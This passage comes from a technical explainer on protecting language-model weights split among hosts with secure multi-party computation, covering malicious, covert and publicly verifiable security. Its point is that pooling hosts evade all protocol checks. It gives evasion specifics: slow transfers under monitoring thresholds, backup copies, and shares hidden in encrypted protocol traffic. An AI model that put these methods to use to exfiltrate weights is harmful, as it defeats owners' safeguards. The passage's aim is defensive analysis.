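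Some protocols let outsiders audit the computation, but their descriptions are easy to misread. *Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Baum, Damgård and Orlandi, 2014) extends SPDZ, a protocol for dishonest majorities, so that anyone with the transcript can check the output even if all the servers are corrupt. The extension roughly doubles the work of the online phase. *Publicly Auditable MPC-as-a-Service with succinct verification and universal setup* (Kanjalkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a version for outsourced computation. Each client publishes a commitment to its input, which hides the input but prevents later changes. The servers publish a short proof that they applied the right function to the committed inputs, and anyone can check it. In a test with 32 servers and a computation of over a million constraints, producing the proof took 678 seconds and checking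 it took less than 40 milliseconds.

Kanjalkar and colleagues state that when more than t servers are corrupt, the audit still guarantees a correct result, but confidentiality is lost. A provider could therefore truthfully advertise a service that anyone can audit even if every host is corrupt. Hosts that had pooled the weights would pass every audit because their answers would be correct. Li and Zhang mention a common technique in which all servers take part in a proof of the result, so that users can verify it even if the servers collude. This protects against servers that collude to pass off a wrong answer.

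If all the hosts pool their shares, no honest host remains to run a test. The user still receives correct answers, and the owner, having handed out the shares, sees no more than the user or auditor does. Dziembowski and colleagues add that a dealer who cannot tell whether shareholders have colluded cannot prove it to a judge either. The hosts also satisfy the inequality for covert security, even though nobody has detected anything. Its left side is the probability that all honest parties report the same corrupted party, which is automatically 1 when there are no honest parties.

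### Honest-looking parties

The idea that a party can misbehave while appearing honest dates from the 1990s. In *Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation*, Canetti, Feige and colleagues (1996) asked how far parties can be trusted to follow instructions that outsiders cannot verify, such as erasing data. They pointed out that stockbrokers keep records of their clients' orders and operating systems often mark old memory as free without erasing it.

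They distinguished several degrees of misbehaviour:

| Type of party | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Non-erasing | Follow the protocol but keep a record of everything |
| Honest-looking | Run any other program internally, as long as no external test can tell the difference |
| Weakly honest | Deviate in any way that looks honest to the other parties in the protocol, even if some other test would expose it |

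An honest-looking party deviates from the protocol only in ways that even an unexpected audit would not expose. Canetti and colleagues give an example that uses a one-way permutation f, a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse and never gives the same result for two different inputs. The party is supposed to choose a random number r, but it instead chooses a random s and sets r = f(s). The number r is as random as the protocol requires, but the party also knows s, which it could not feasibly have computed from r.

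In *Secure Computation with Honest-Looking Parties*, Canetti and Ostrovsky (1999) studied the case in which every party may deviate from the protocol. They argued that even an "honest" party might deviate if it is certain to go unpunished because its inputs and outputs look like those of a party that follows it. Researchers had thought secure computation very hard, if not impossible, in this case. Canetti and Ostrovsky proved that, given secure channels and one-way functions, parties can still securely compute any function that is feasible to compute.

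This result does not protect an owner whose hosts pool their shares, since any k shares still determine the weights. In Canetti and colleagues' terms, semi-honest parties, including honest-looking ones, "do not collaborate". Their non-erasing party comes closest to a host that keeps a copy of its share, but the owner still has to assume that the host will not give that copy to another host.

Work on passive security allows for collaboration. According to *Secure Multi-Party Computation with a Dishonest Majority via Quantum Means* (2009), the standard assumption is that all parties follow the protocol exactly and corrupted parties can cheat only by communicating more with each other. Pooling is cheating of this kind. A security proof for t corrupted hosts covers pooling by up to t hosts and doesn't require anyone to detect it. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction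 for blockchains, where other parties can detect and punish active misbehaviour but information leaks are "often impossible to detect".

### Four premises of the proof

The proof relies on four premises about the hosts and their surroundings:

1. Pooling hosts send every protocol message as prescribed.
2. They exchange shares over channels that nobody else observes.
3. They do not let the recovered weights influence anything that others observe.
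4. They can copy a share without leaving a trace.

Hosts have good reason to send the prescribed messages, since they lose nothing by it and it keeps the service running. The proof still holds, with a slightly weaker conclusion, if they depart from those messages in a small way. Suppose host 2 has no private channel and hides its share in the protocol's own traffic, by encrypting it and using the result where the protocol calls for random values. Good encryption looks random, so host 3 cannot feasibly tell these values from the prescribed ones. The two alarm rates are then no longer exactly equal, but for any feasible test they differ only by a negligible amount.

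The assumption that hosts can communicate unobserved is realistic for companies with staff, telephones and internet connections. *Collusion-Free Protocols* does without this assumption, but to prevent coalitions, honest players must stop the protocol as soon as they detect any communication it does not prescribe. The players therefore cannot rely only on private channels. The paper applies this to games such as poker, in which players announce their moves publicly. An owner who wanted the same protection would have to watch everything that passes between the hosts, including a disk carried from one building to another.

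Hosts that recover the weights might sell them or launch a competing service, and the owner might then recognise the model. But this would happen only after the weights had been taken, and it would not necessarily show who took them, since any of three pairs of hosts could have done so in a 2-of-3 scheme. If the hosts only study the weights or run the model privately, the owner would not have this chance to recognise it.

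Ordinary data can be copied perfectly, and a perfect copy leaves no evidence on the original. Canetti and colleagues described an external device that copies every memory location a protocol uses, regardless of how the protocol works. *Proofs of No Intrusion* (Goyal and Raizes, 2025) starts from the same difficulty. All 50 US states require companies to notify people affected by a breach of their personal data, but no test can reliably establish whether someone has copied data from ordinary storage.

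Unlike ordinary data, an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. In the scheme by Goyal and Raizes, a server stores encrypted data partly as a quantum state. The client can test the server repeatedly from an ordinary computer without destroying the data. The test checks a different property of the state from the one needed for decryption. If someone splits the state between the server and a thief, there is only a negligible chance that the server passes the test and the thief can decrypt, even if the thief later obtains the keys and has unlimited computing power. The scheme assumes a form of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. It covers only storage, but hosts would also have to run a language model on shares held in quantum form. Today's systems keep their shares as ordinary numbers on ordinary processors.

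### Timing and load

The view in the proof includes the messages host 3 receives, but not when they arrive. In a real service, copying a large file takes up disk and network capacity, so a pooling host might answer more slowly while it copies. An owner could measure the delay, or monitor the hosts' power use and outgoing traffic, and the equation does not rule out detecting pooling this way. In the terms of Canetti and colleagues, hosts that show up in such measurements are only weakly honest, because they look honest within the protocol but a test outside it might expose them.

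How much an owner could learn this way depends largely on how the hosts copy their shares. Sending a 56 GB share of a 7-billion-parameter model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes seven and a half minutes at full speed, which might well slow down queries. Spread over 30 days, the same transfer needs only about 22 kilobytes per second, which would be hard to see next to SOAL's 261 GB per token. A host could also copy its share from a backup disk without touching the machine that answers queries.

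Even if copying did affect the measurements, the owner would have little evidence of it. Suppose copying triples the chance of an alarm that day, from 1% to 3%. Over 1,000 days, the expected number of alarms rises from 10 to 10.02. The dishonest coin-tosser can be detected because it cheats on every toss, but hosts need to copy their shares only once.

A measured slowdown can also have an innocent cause, such as a backup, a software update or a failing disk. Aumann and Lindell had to address false accusations even for crashes, which are easier to observe. Their basic definitions allow a protocol to treat a party that stops midway as a cheater. They also offer a stricter version, in which a party that merely halts has only a negligible chance of being reported, but warn that it may be too demanding for some protocols.

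They also point out that an attacker knows any traffic analysis written into a protocol and may be able to get round it. Hosts that know the owner's threshold for suspicious traffic can stay below it. An owner who kept the monitoring rules secret, or installed meters at the hosts' sites, might catch hosts that copy their shares carelessly. The chance of catching them would depend on the meters and on how careful the hosts are, and the protocol's security proof covers neither.

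## Judging a claim of malicious security

A host that sends wrong messages may be able to steal weights without another host's help. Suppose the last step of a model multiplies an internal value h by a secret weight w and returns the product to the user. One host opens a user account and asks the same question twice. It follows the protocol the first time, but the second time it adds 1 to its additive share of h. The hosts then compute w(h + 1) instead of wh, so the two answers differ by w. With w = 42 and h = 10, working modulo 101, the answers are 16 and 58, and the difference is 42. A semi-honest protocol does not prevent this, because its security proof assumes that every host follows the protocol.

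Maliciously secure protocols add checks that catch such a host. *SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025), a survey with benchmarks of 25 protocols, explains that the checks force attackers to prove that they behave as an honest party would. The guarantee holds only for up to t corrupted hosts, and a host that gives away its share counts as one of them. The survey also lists collusion with other corrupted parties among the things a malicious attacker may do, but this does not mean that the checks cover pooling.

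### Proving that each message is correct

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson published the oldest general method in 1987. Each host first commits to its inputs and random values. The hosts choose the random values so that no host can pick convenient ones. Each host then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to every message. The proof convinces the other hosts that the message follows from the committed values and the messages received so far under the protocol's rules, and it reveals nothing else.

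In the earlier multiplication, host 1 held 59 as its share of the weight and 35 as its share of the mask, so it had to send 24. Its proof would show that 24 is the difference between two committed numbers, without revealing either. If host 1 sent 25 instead, that statement would be false, and host 1 could produce a convincing proof only with negligible probability. If the hosts only pool their shares, host 1 still sends 24 and the statement is true.

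A stronger proof system would not change this. A host can prove that it knows its share and used it correctly, but not that nobody else knows it, because the share is the number 59 whether one host has it or two. Asking the hosts to prove a different statement, such as "I have never sent my share to anyone", would not help either, because nothing they commit to or send depends on whether that is true, as shown earlier.

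Attaching a proof to every message is expensive, as De Viti and colleagues point out, and later protocols mostly use cheaper checks.

### Tags that a cheat cannot forge

Damgård, Pastro and colleagues (2012), in *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*, introduced SPDZ, the model for many of today's maliciously secure protocols. In SPDZ, every secret value carries a message authentication code, or tag, which is the value multiplied by a secret key. If the key is 7 and the value is 42, the tag is 294, or 92 modulo 101. The hosts hold the value, the key and the tag as additive shares, for example:

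| | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 30 | 60 | 53 | 42 |
| Key | 20 | 50 | 38 | 7 |
| Tag | 11 | 80 | 1 | 92 |

Suppose host 3 tries to change the value to 43 by announcing 54 instead of 53. The tag for 43 is 7 × 43 = 301, or 99 modulo 101, so host 3 also has to raise its share of the tag by 7, which is the key. Host 3 has only its own share of the key, and every key from 0 to 100 is still possible, so it guesses correctly with probability 1/101. With a 64-bit prime, the size Damgård and colleagues tested, the probability is about 1 in 18 billion billion.

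The hosts need the key to check a tag, but anyone who knows the key can forge tags. Damgård and colleagues resolve this by postponing the check. During the run, the hosts use the values they open without verifying them. At the end they draw a random number e and combine all the opened values a₁, a₂, …, a_T into a single sum:

a = e·a₁ + e²·a₂ + … + eᵀ·a_T

Each host computes its share of the tag for this sum and commits to it. The hosts reveal the key only after they have all committed, when it is too late for a cheating host to use it.

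Wrong values are unlikely to cancel out in the sum, because a cheat has to choose its errors before the hosts draw e, and a polynomial of degree T is zero for at most T values of e. The probability that a cheat escapes, including by guessing the key, is at most (T + 1)/p, where p is the prime. Producing one token with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 7 billion multiplications. If each multiplication opens two masked values, T is about 14 billion, and with a 64-bit prime the probability is below one in a billion.

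The hosts must also check the Beaver triples, because a triple whose c differs from ab gives a wrong product even if every tag is valid. Damgård and colleagues test each triple against a second one, which the hosts then discard. The hosts draw a random number r and open a combination of the two triples that equals rΔ − Δ′, where Δ and Δ′ are the errors in the first and second triple. If both triples are correct, the result is zero. If Δ is not zero, only one of the p possible values of r gives zero, so a cheating host would have to predict r to pass the test.

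Systems for transformers mostly compute modulo a power of two, such as 2⁶⁴, where simple tags are much weaker. De Viti and colleagues put the failure rate at 1/2. If a host adds 2⁶³ to a value, the tag should rise by 2⁶³ times the key, which is 0 modulo 2⁶⁴ if the key is even and 2⁶³ if it is odd. The host therefore only has to guess whether the key is even or odd. Protocols such as SPDZ2k, a version of SPDZ for powers of two, lengthen the values and the key by s extra bits, which reduces the failure rate to 2⁻ˢ, or about one in a trillion for s = 40. A claim of malicious security for such a system should therefore state s.

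Pooling changes none of this arithmetic. If host 3 gives host 1 its share, 53, and also announces 53 in the protocol, the value is still 42 and the tag is still 92.

### Checking shares against commitments or copies

Verifiable secret sharing protects hosts from a dealer who hands out inconsistent shares. In the earlier 2-of-3 example, the shares of 42 were 59, 76 and 93. If the dealer gives host 3 the number 94 instead, hosts 1 and 2 recover 42, hosts 1 and 3 recover 92, and hosts 2 and 3 recover 40. To let hosts detect this, the dealer can publish commitments to the two coefficients of the line, 42 and 17. With a suitable type of commitment, anyone can add the commitments together or multiply them by known numbers without opening them. Host 3 can then calculate a commitment to 42 + 3 × 17 and find that its 94 does not match.

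An owner has little reason to hand out bad shares of its own model. But in many protocols for honest majorities, the hosts split their intermediate results into new shares after a multiplication, so each host also acts as a dealer and could hand out bad shares. The commitments also expose a host that later presents a different share from the one it received.

*Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation* (Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues, 2022) uses commitments in a similar way in a SPDZ-type protocol. Every host's share has a public commitment, which everyone updates as the computation proceeds. When a host opens a share, anyone can check it against the commitment and see who sent a wrong one.

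A copied share matches its commitment as well as the original does. Commitments can even make pooling easier. If host 2 offers to sell its share, it can include the random value that opens the commitment, which lets host 1 verify that the share is genuine. Without the commitment, host 1 might have to trust host 2.

Three-host protocols with replicated sharing can instead compare copies of the shares. Suppose the owner splits 42 into 20, 50 and 73, which add up to 143, or 42 modulo 101. Host 1 gets 20 and 50, host 2 gets 50 and 73, and host 3 gets 73 and 20. To open the value to host 1, hosts 2 and 3 both send it the missing 73. If host 2 sends 74, host 1 receives two different numbers and stops, although it cannot tell which is wrong. If host 2 instead sends the 73 to host 1 privately when the protocol is not opening the value, host 1 learns the weight, and the copies still agree the next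 time the protocol compares them.

Mosformer combines this kind of redundancy with tags. Each pair of hosts carries out part of every comparison, so if one host is corrupt, at least one pair is still honest. The hosts then check a tag on the combined result to detect errors that the corrupt host added.

### What happens when a check fails

In most maliciously secure protocols, the hosts stop when they detect cheating, which cryptographers call security with abort. In the original SPDZ, they do not find out who cheated. Damgård and colleagues note that the standard definition of security does not require identifying the cheater, and that they did not know how to do so without making their protocol less efficient. De Viti and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by triggering one abort after another. For a hosted model, that would cause an outage without revealing which host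 was responsible.

A protocol with identifiable abort names at least one cheating party when it stops. In *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference*, Wang, Dani and colleagues (2025) aim for a stronger version, complete identifiability, in which the honest parties always agree on who misbehaved. They also aim for guaranteed output, or robustness, meaning the honest parties get a correct result whatever the malicious ones do. To avoid the usual need for an honest majority, Wang and colleagues add a third party trusted to follow the protocol.

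Public accountability extends the naming of cheats to outsiders. Rivinius and colleagues define it through a judge, an algorithm that reads the public record and outputs a result or "abort", along with a list of parties to blame. If k is the number of shares needed to recover a secret and n is the number of hosts, their definition has three conditions, which may fail only with negligible probability:

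1. The judge blames only corrupted parties.
2. If the judge outputs a result, it is correct.
3. If the judge outputs "abort", the list contains more than n − k parties.

With five hosts and k = 3, two malicious hosts cannot stop the service, and an abort exposes at least three malicious hosts. Raising k to 5 makes pooling harder, but any one host can then stop the service.

All these outcomes depend on a host sending something wrong or failing to send something. Rivinius and colleagues prove that their judge blames every party whose message fails verification. They add that nothing in their ideal model shows whether a corrupted party is misbehaving or still following the protocol. When k or more hosts are corrupt, the attacker gets all the secret inputs in the ideal model, yet public accountability still holds, even if every host is corrupt. Hosts that only copy the weights would pass, as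 with the public audits described earlier, and the judge's list would be empty. Rivinius and colleagues suggest financial or contractual penalties for the parties the judge blames, but these would not deter pooling, because pooling hosts already send correct messages.

Guaranteeing output can even make pooling easier. In the protocol by Wang and colleagues, every server holds encrypted copies of all the shares, and a third party holds the keys. When the third party confirms an accusation, it publishes the accused server's key, and the other servers decrypt that server's share and carry on without it. The protocol does not guarantee output when n − 1 servers are malicious, because the one remaining server would then have every share and could recover the secret.

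Wang and colleagues designed this scheme to protect users' inputs. If an owner stored weights the same way on five hosts, recovering them would at first take all five shares. After the third party had exposed three hosts, the other two could recover the weights together. The third party could also recover the weights with the help of a single host, because the third party has the keys and the host has the encrypted shares. The owner would therefore have to count the third party as a possible colluder from the start.

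### Whether the coalition also gets the key

Hosts that have recovered the weights may also be able to falsify answers, if they can recover the secret key behind the tags. Whether they can depends on how the protocol shares the key:

| Protocol family | Hosts needed for the weights | Hosts needed for the key | Can hosts that recover the weights forge results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDZ, weights in additive shares | All n | All n | Yes, but only users are left to deceive |
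| SPDZ, weights stored with k below n | k | All n | Not by forging tags, unless all n collude |
| A separate key for each host | k | Each host keeps its own | Not to a host that keeps its key secret |
| Three hosts, replicated sharing | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Shamir sharing with tags, same threshold for the key | k | k | They can forge tags, but spare shares may expose them |
| Zero-knowledge proofs or public commitments | k | No secret key | No, if the cryptography and its setup are sound |

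Mosformer belongs to the replicated family. Its tag key and weights are both in 2-of-3 form, so any two hosts can recover them. In the toy example, two hosts that know the key is 7 could replace 42 with 43, attach the tag 99, and pass the third host's check. They could also agree on a false copy to send to the third host. The guarantees of secrecy and correctness therefore both fail once a second host is corrupt. Users' data is also at risk. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), which tolerates one corrupt server out of three, warns that collusion beyond this limit can expose the computation's intermediate values.

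The second row of the table covers the earlier case of an all-but-one protocol running on weights stored in 2-of-3 form. Two hosts can compute the weight 42 but not the key, because they lack the third host's share of the key. They run a high risk of detection if they falsify a later step of the computation, although they may be able to submit false shares at the start if nothing checks them. The service can therefore keep giving correct, verified answers after the two hosts have stolen the weights.

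Damgård and colleagues describe a design older than SPDZ in which each host has its own key and each share carries a separate tag for every host. A coalition never obtains an honest host's key, even if every other host joins it. But the number of tags grows with the square of the number of hosts, so Damgård and colleagues switched to a single shared key.

With Shamir sharing, the honest hosts' shares can reveal tampering even if colluding hosts have learned the key. Suppose five hosts hold points on the line 42 + 17i modulo 101, so their shares are 59, 76, 93, 9 and 26. Hosts 1 and 2 can pool their shares to recover the weight and, if the key has the same threshold, the key as well. But if they announce 60 and 77 when the hosts open the value, the three honest shares are enough to show that the five numbers no longer lie on one line, whether or not the tags are valid.

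A service that answers many queries has to keep the key for its tags secret from one query to the next. In the 2012 version of SPDZ, the hosts reveal the key at the end of a run, so any host could then forge tags on the weights stored for the next query. Later versions check the tags without revealing the key, so an owner should ask which version the hosts run.

### What the extra security costs

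In recent machine learning measurements, malicious security slowed computation by about three to sixty times. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) has one of the more direct comparisons, using two parties and the same general-purpose software, MP-SPDZ, to verify how a small image classifier responds to slight changes in its input. Switching from a semi-honest protocol to the malicious protocol SPDZ2k raised the online time from 183 to 586 seconds and the traffic from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. The paper's own semi-honest design, which has no malicious version yet, needed only 4.3 seconds and 113 megabytes, so specialised engineering made a much larger difference than the security level did.

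The slowdown was larger in *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data* (2026), where three parties jointly produced artificial gene-activity data. The malicious protocol took 30 to 60 times as long as the semi-honest one. Both needed the same number of communication rounds, so the extra time must come from the work and data within each round.

Some of the overhead comes in the preparatory phase, which is easy to overlook in a headline figure. In Damgård and colleagues' tests with three parties, a multiplication took 0.05 milliseconds online but about 13 milliseconds to prepare. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) shows the same pattern on newer systems, which combined updates to a model that recognises traffic signs. The semi-honest protocols finished in about 30 seconds, while SPDZ2k generated over 285 gigabytes of preparatory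 data. A malicious protocol that assumes an honest majority had moderate overhead. The paper suggests doing the preparation while vehicles are parked, but a busy model-hosting service may have no idle time.

Cheng and colleagues report that Privformer, an earlier maliciously secure system, is about five times slower than the semi-honest Ditto on a basic transformer. Comparisons take up half of Privformer's running time on a local network and over 80% on a slower one, which is why Mosformer is designed mainly to speed them up. Lv and colleagues report a "performance collapse" when older maliciously secure frameworks run large models, partly because the traffic for non-linear steps grows with the square of the number of hosts. This matters to an owner who wants to add hosts to raise k. De Viti and colleagues also found that Shamir protocols with SPDZ-style tags slow down more than plain ones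 as hosts join, because the tags require extra messages between every pair of hosts.

A slow network can make a malicious protocol faster than a semi-honest one. When De Viti and colleagues limited the bandwidth, a malicious three-party protocol performed comparisons faster than a semi-honest protocol based on Yao's garbled circuits, which sends far more data.

An owner therefore cannot rank two offers by their security labels alone. Suppose one service uses a malicious protocol with replicated shares on three hosts, and another uses a semi-honest protocol with additive shares on five. In the first service, a lone host cannot extract weights by tampering with internal values, but any two hosts can pool their shares and recover the whole model. In the second, all five hosts must pool their shares to recover the model, but a single host with a user account could try the attack from the start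 of this section. A malicious protocol with additive shares on five hosts protects against both attacks even if four hosts are corrupt, but such protocols usually need the most computation and communication.

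## Judging a claim of covert or publicly verifiable security

Covert security is meant as a more efficient alternative to malicious security. A host can cheat, but the other hosts catch it with at least a stated probability, the deterrence factor ε. If the protocol is also publicly verifiable, they obtain a certificate that proves the cheating to outsiders such as the model's owner. The definition of covert security does not count pooling shares as cheating, and no certificate drawn from the protocol's messages can prove that hosts pooled them, so neither guarantee deters pooling, even by companies with reputations to lose.

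### Detection in proportion to the cheating

Aumann and Lindell designed covert security for parties that would cheat if they could get away with it, but for whom the embarrassment and bad press of being caught would be too damaging. They expect to find such parties in settings such as business, finance, politics and diplomacy. The definition still covers every attacker, including one that doesn't mind being caught, and leaves users to decide whether the stated probability of detection is high enough to deter the parties they deal with.

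Aumann and Lindell require detection in proportion to the cheating. If an attacker's strategy succeeds in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε·p. They don't require a fixed probability, such as 1/2, for every cheating attacker because no protocol could meet it. Their example is an attacker that follows the protocol with probability 0.99 and cheats otherwise. Nobody can catch it in more than 1% of runs, because it does nothing wrong in the others. With ε = 1/2, the honest parties must catch this attacker with probability at least 0.5%. Cheating still means achieving something that is impossible in the ideal run, so the gap between the real and ideal runs measures it.

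Two similar terms are easy to misread as protection against pooling. "Covert computation" differs from covert security and means that parties hide the fact that they are computing at all. This might help colluding hosts, but it does not protect an owner. Aumann and Lindell also mention an older property called t-detectability, which roughly means that no coalition of t parties can cheat undetected. Here too, "cheat" cannot include pooling, because no protocol can detect pooling from its messages.

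### Three versions of the definition

Aumann and Lindell define covert security in three ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Formulation | What it allows | What the attacker learns if caught |
|---|---|---|
| Failed simulation | The real and ideal runs may differ by a gap Δ, as long as the honest parties catch a cheat with probability at least ε·Δ | Possibly the honest parties' inputs |
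| Explicit cheat | The ideal attacker may send the instruction "cheat". The trusted party hands it the honest parties' inputs and names the cheat with probability ε | The honest parties' inputs |
| Strong explicit cheat | The same instruction, but the trusted party hands over the inputs only if it does not name the cheat | Nothing |

In both explicit formulations, an attacker that escapes detection may also choose the honest parties' results.

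Aumann and Lindell illustrate a weakness of the failed-simulation version with two encrypted messages. The receiver secretly chooses which of the two keys to obtain. A corrupted sender makes one key invalid, so the receiver notices the cheating only if it chose that key. Detection therefore depends on the receiver's secret, and in other protocols an attacker could cheat only when the secret is worth the risk. The explicit formulations rule this out because the attacker must decide whether to cheat before it learns anything. The strong version also denies a caught attacker any reward. Aumann and Lindell compare the weaker rule to letting bank robbers keep the money after their arrest.

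The choice of formulation matters even at ε = 1. Under the explicit-cheat version, the honest parties catch every attempt to cheat, but the attacker may still learn their inputs. Under the strong version, the attacker learns nothing, and Aumann and Lindell prove that the strong version at ε = 1 is equivalent to malicious security with abort. At ε = 0 the definition requires nothing, so a claim of covert security that doesn't give ε may guarantee nothing.

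Scholl, Simkin and Siniscalchi (2022), in *Multiparty Computation with Covert Security and Public Verifiability*, point out that the standard definition of covert security requires the honest parties to agree on who cheated and who stopped the run. Maliciously secure protocols for dishonest majorities usually abort without naming anyone. An owner who wants to know which host caused an outage might therefore get more from a covertly secure protocol than from a maliciously secure one, provided it meets the full definition.

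### Cut-and-choose on garbled circuits

Most covertly secure protocols use cut-and-choose, in which one party prepares several copies of something and another inspects all but one. Aumann and Lindell apply it to garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s for two-party computation.

Suppose two hosts hold additive shares of the weights. They write the computation as a circuit of logic gates, such as AND and OR. For every wire in the circuit, host 1 draws two random keys, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. It then replaces each gate with a table of encrypted entries. If host 2 holds one key for each of a gate's input wires, it can decrypt exactly one entry in the table, which contains a key for the output wire. Host 2 can therefore evaluate the circuit gate by gate without learning which bits the keys stand for.

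Host 2 needs the keys for its own input, but host 1 must not learn that input. The hosts therefore use oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and a receiver gets one of them. The sender does not learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the other.

Host 1 can cheat by building the wrong circuit, for example one that includes host 2's share of the weights in a result meant for host 1. To prevent this, host 1 has to build ℓ circuits. Host 2 picks one at random to use, and host 1 reveals how it built the rest. A single bad circuit goes undetected only if host 2 picks it, which has probability 1/ℓ.

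Host 1 can also tamper with the keys. For example, it can supply a worthless key for the value 1 of one of host 2's input bits. If the bit is 0, host 2 receives a good key and notices nothing. If the bit is 1, host 2 has to complain, which reveals the bit. The remedy is to split each input bit into m random bits, with an odd number of ones if the original is 1 and an even number if it is 0. The bit 1 could become 0, 1 and 0, for instance. Any m − 1 of these pieces are random whatever the original bit is, so host 1 learns something only if it tampers with all m. It then goes undetected only if it guesses every piece correctly, which has probability at most 1/2ᵐ⁻¹.

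Host 1 could limit the tampering to the keys of one circuit. Host 2 then detects it only if it inspects that circuit and also received a bad key, so the two probabilities multiply:

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2¹⁻ᵐ)

| Circuits (ℓ) | Pieces per input bit (m) | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 2/3 × 3/4 = 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3/4 × 7/8 ≈ 0.66 |
| 10 | 10 | 9/10 × 511/512 ≈ 0.9 |

Circuit traffic grows in proportion to ℓ, and the number of oblivious transfers grows in proportion to m. This made covert security attractive at the time. Aumann and Lindell wrote that a comparable maliciously secure protocol needed a repetition parameter of at least 680 for a reasonable error rate, although researchers conjectured that 160 would be enough.

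None of these inspections reveals pooling, because host 1 can still build ℓ correct circuits and supply the right keys after host 2 has emailed it the other share. If there are only two hosts, pooling also leaves no honest host to carry out the inspections.

### What the bound promises when hosts pool

With more than two hosts, an honest one may remain. An owner might then hope that a high enough ε would enable it to detect pooling. Some examples show what the failed-simulation bound, ε·Δ, guarantees:

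| Behaviour | Gap Δ | Guaranteed detection at ε = 0.5 | Guaranteed detection at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A host cheats successfully in every run | About 1 | 50% | 100% |
| A host cheats in one run in 100 | About 0.01 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Hosts pool shares that the theorem treats as their own inputs | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The gap in the last row is zero because the ideal attacker has the same shares. Raising ε does not help detect pooling, since ε only multiplies the gap. If a theorem has a trusted party hold the weights, pooling by up to t hosts also leaves no gap.

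Under a theorem of that second type, there is a gap when k hosts pool their shares, but an earlier section showed that the failed-simulation version then allows no useful ε. The explicit formulations also rule out a useful ε. A simulator that lacks the weights could obtain them by sending "cheat", but the trusted party would then name a corrupted host with probability ε. In the real run, the pooling hosts send correct messages, so the honest hosts name nobody. The two runs would therefore be distinguishable unless ε were negligible.

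### Turning detection into evidence

In ordinary covert security, only the honest parties learn who cheated. Asharov and Orlandi observed in *Calling out Cheaters* (2012) that this may not deter a powerful party. If a large company cheats a private citizen, the citizen knows but can't convince a court or other customers, because anyone can fabricate a transcript that shows the company cheating. An owner who takes no part in the computation has the same problem as the court. If host 3 accuses host 1, the owner can't tell whether host 1 cheated or host 3 is lying to get rid of a competitor.

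Asharov and Orlandi point out two problems with simply having the hosts sign every message. A party that realises it is about to be exposed can stop responding before it signs the incriminating message. Publishing the signed messages may also reveal the victim's secrets. In one of their examples, Alice has to publish her decryption key to prove that Bob cheated, and Bob can then use it to read her private input.

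They use signed oblivious transfer to deal with the early exit. In their version of Aumann and Lindell's protocol, host 1 prepares a response for each circuit that host 2 might choose to keep. Each response contains what host 2 needs to inspect the other circuits. Host 2 receives one response with host 1's signature on it, and host 1 does not learn which one. Host 1 therefore has to commit to all the responses without knowing which one host 2 will see, so it can no longer wait for host 2's choice and quit only if that choice would expose its cheating.

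The signature must also cover the choice. Otherwise host 1 could prepare a response to a single choice and submit it under every option. Host 2 would notice that the response did not match its request, but could not prove to anyone else which request it had made.

A publicly verifiable protocol comes with two additional algorithms. Blame takes the view of an honest party that has detected cheating and produces a certificate. Judgement takes a certificate and returns either the identity of the cheat or "none". Asharov and Orlandi set three conditions:

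1. The protocol is covertly secure in the strong explicit-cheat sense, even though the attacker gets to see the certificate. The certificate therefore cannot expose the victim's input.
2. If an honest party detects a cheat, Judgement names that cheat, except with negligible probability.
3. No attacker can produce a certificate for which Judgement names an honest party, except with negligible probability.

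The protocol's three kinds of certificate prove that a party built a wrong circuit, opened a commitment incorrectly, or supplied keys that do not fit the circuit. Each certificate consists of signed data that contradict the protocol's rules.

Producing this evidence adds little overhead. Asharov and Orlandi describe their protocol as almost as efficient as Aumann and Lindell's, but its oblivious transfers were relatively slow because each input bit required public-key operations. Kolesnikov and Malozemoff (2015), in *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free*, made the method compatible with a technique that produces many oblivious transfers from a few. Compared with a similar covert protocol without certificates, their protocol adds little more than four signatures and somewhat more data for the transfers.

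A maliciously secure protocol also meets Asharov and Orlandi's definition, with ε negligibly close to 1. Blame then never runs and Judgement always returns "none", since no cheating can succeed and an abort doesn't count. A provider could therefore truthfully call a service publicly verifiable even though the service can never produce a certificate. An owner who wants evidence should ask which kinds of misbehaviour lead to a certificate.

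### Why a correct transcript cannot convict anyone

Suppose an owner wants Judgement to convict hosts 1 and 2 of pooling on the basis of what host 3 saw. Host 3's view has the same distribution as in an honest run, so if host 3 applies Blame to it, then

Pr[Judgement names host 1 | hosts 1 and 2 pool] = Pr[Judgement names host 1 | all hosts honest] ≤ μ(n)

where μ is again negligible. The equality holds because both algorithms have only the view to work with. The upper bound follows from the rule against framing. That rule covers every attacker, including one that controls host 3, follows the protocol and then runs Blame on what it has seen. If this produced a valid certificate against a pooling host, it would do so just as often against an honest one.

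A certificate proving that hosts pooled their shares would have to contain something an honest host never produces, such as a signed message handing over its share. The protocol does not make colluding hosts produce anything like this.

The rule against framing still helps an owner. Each host signs with its own key, which the other hosts cannot reconstruct from their shares of the weights, so even if four of five hosts have recovered the model, they cannot fabricate a certificate against the fifth.

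### How large a penalty has to be

Asharov and Orlandi also work out how high ε must be to deter a rational party. Let U_h be the party's payoff for honest behaviour, U_c its payoff for successful cheating, and U_f its payoff for a failed attempt. Cheating succeeds with probability 1 − ε and fails with probability ε, so honesty pays better if

ε·U_f + (1 − ε)·U_c < U_h

which rearranges to

ε > (U_c − U_h) / (U_c − U_f)

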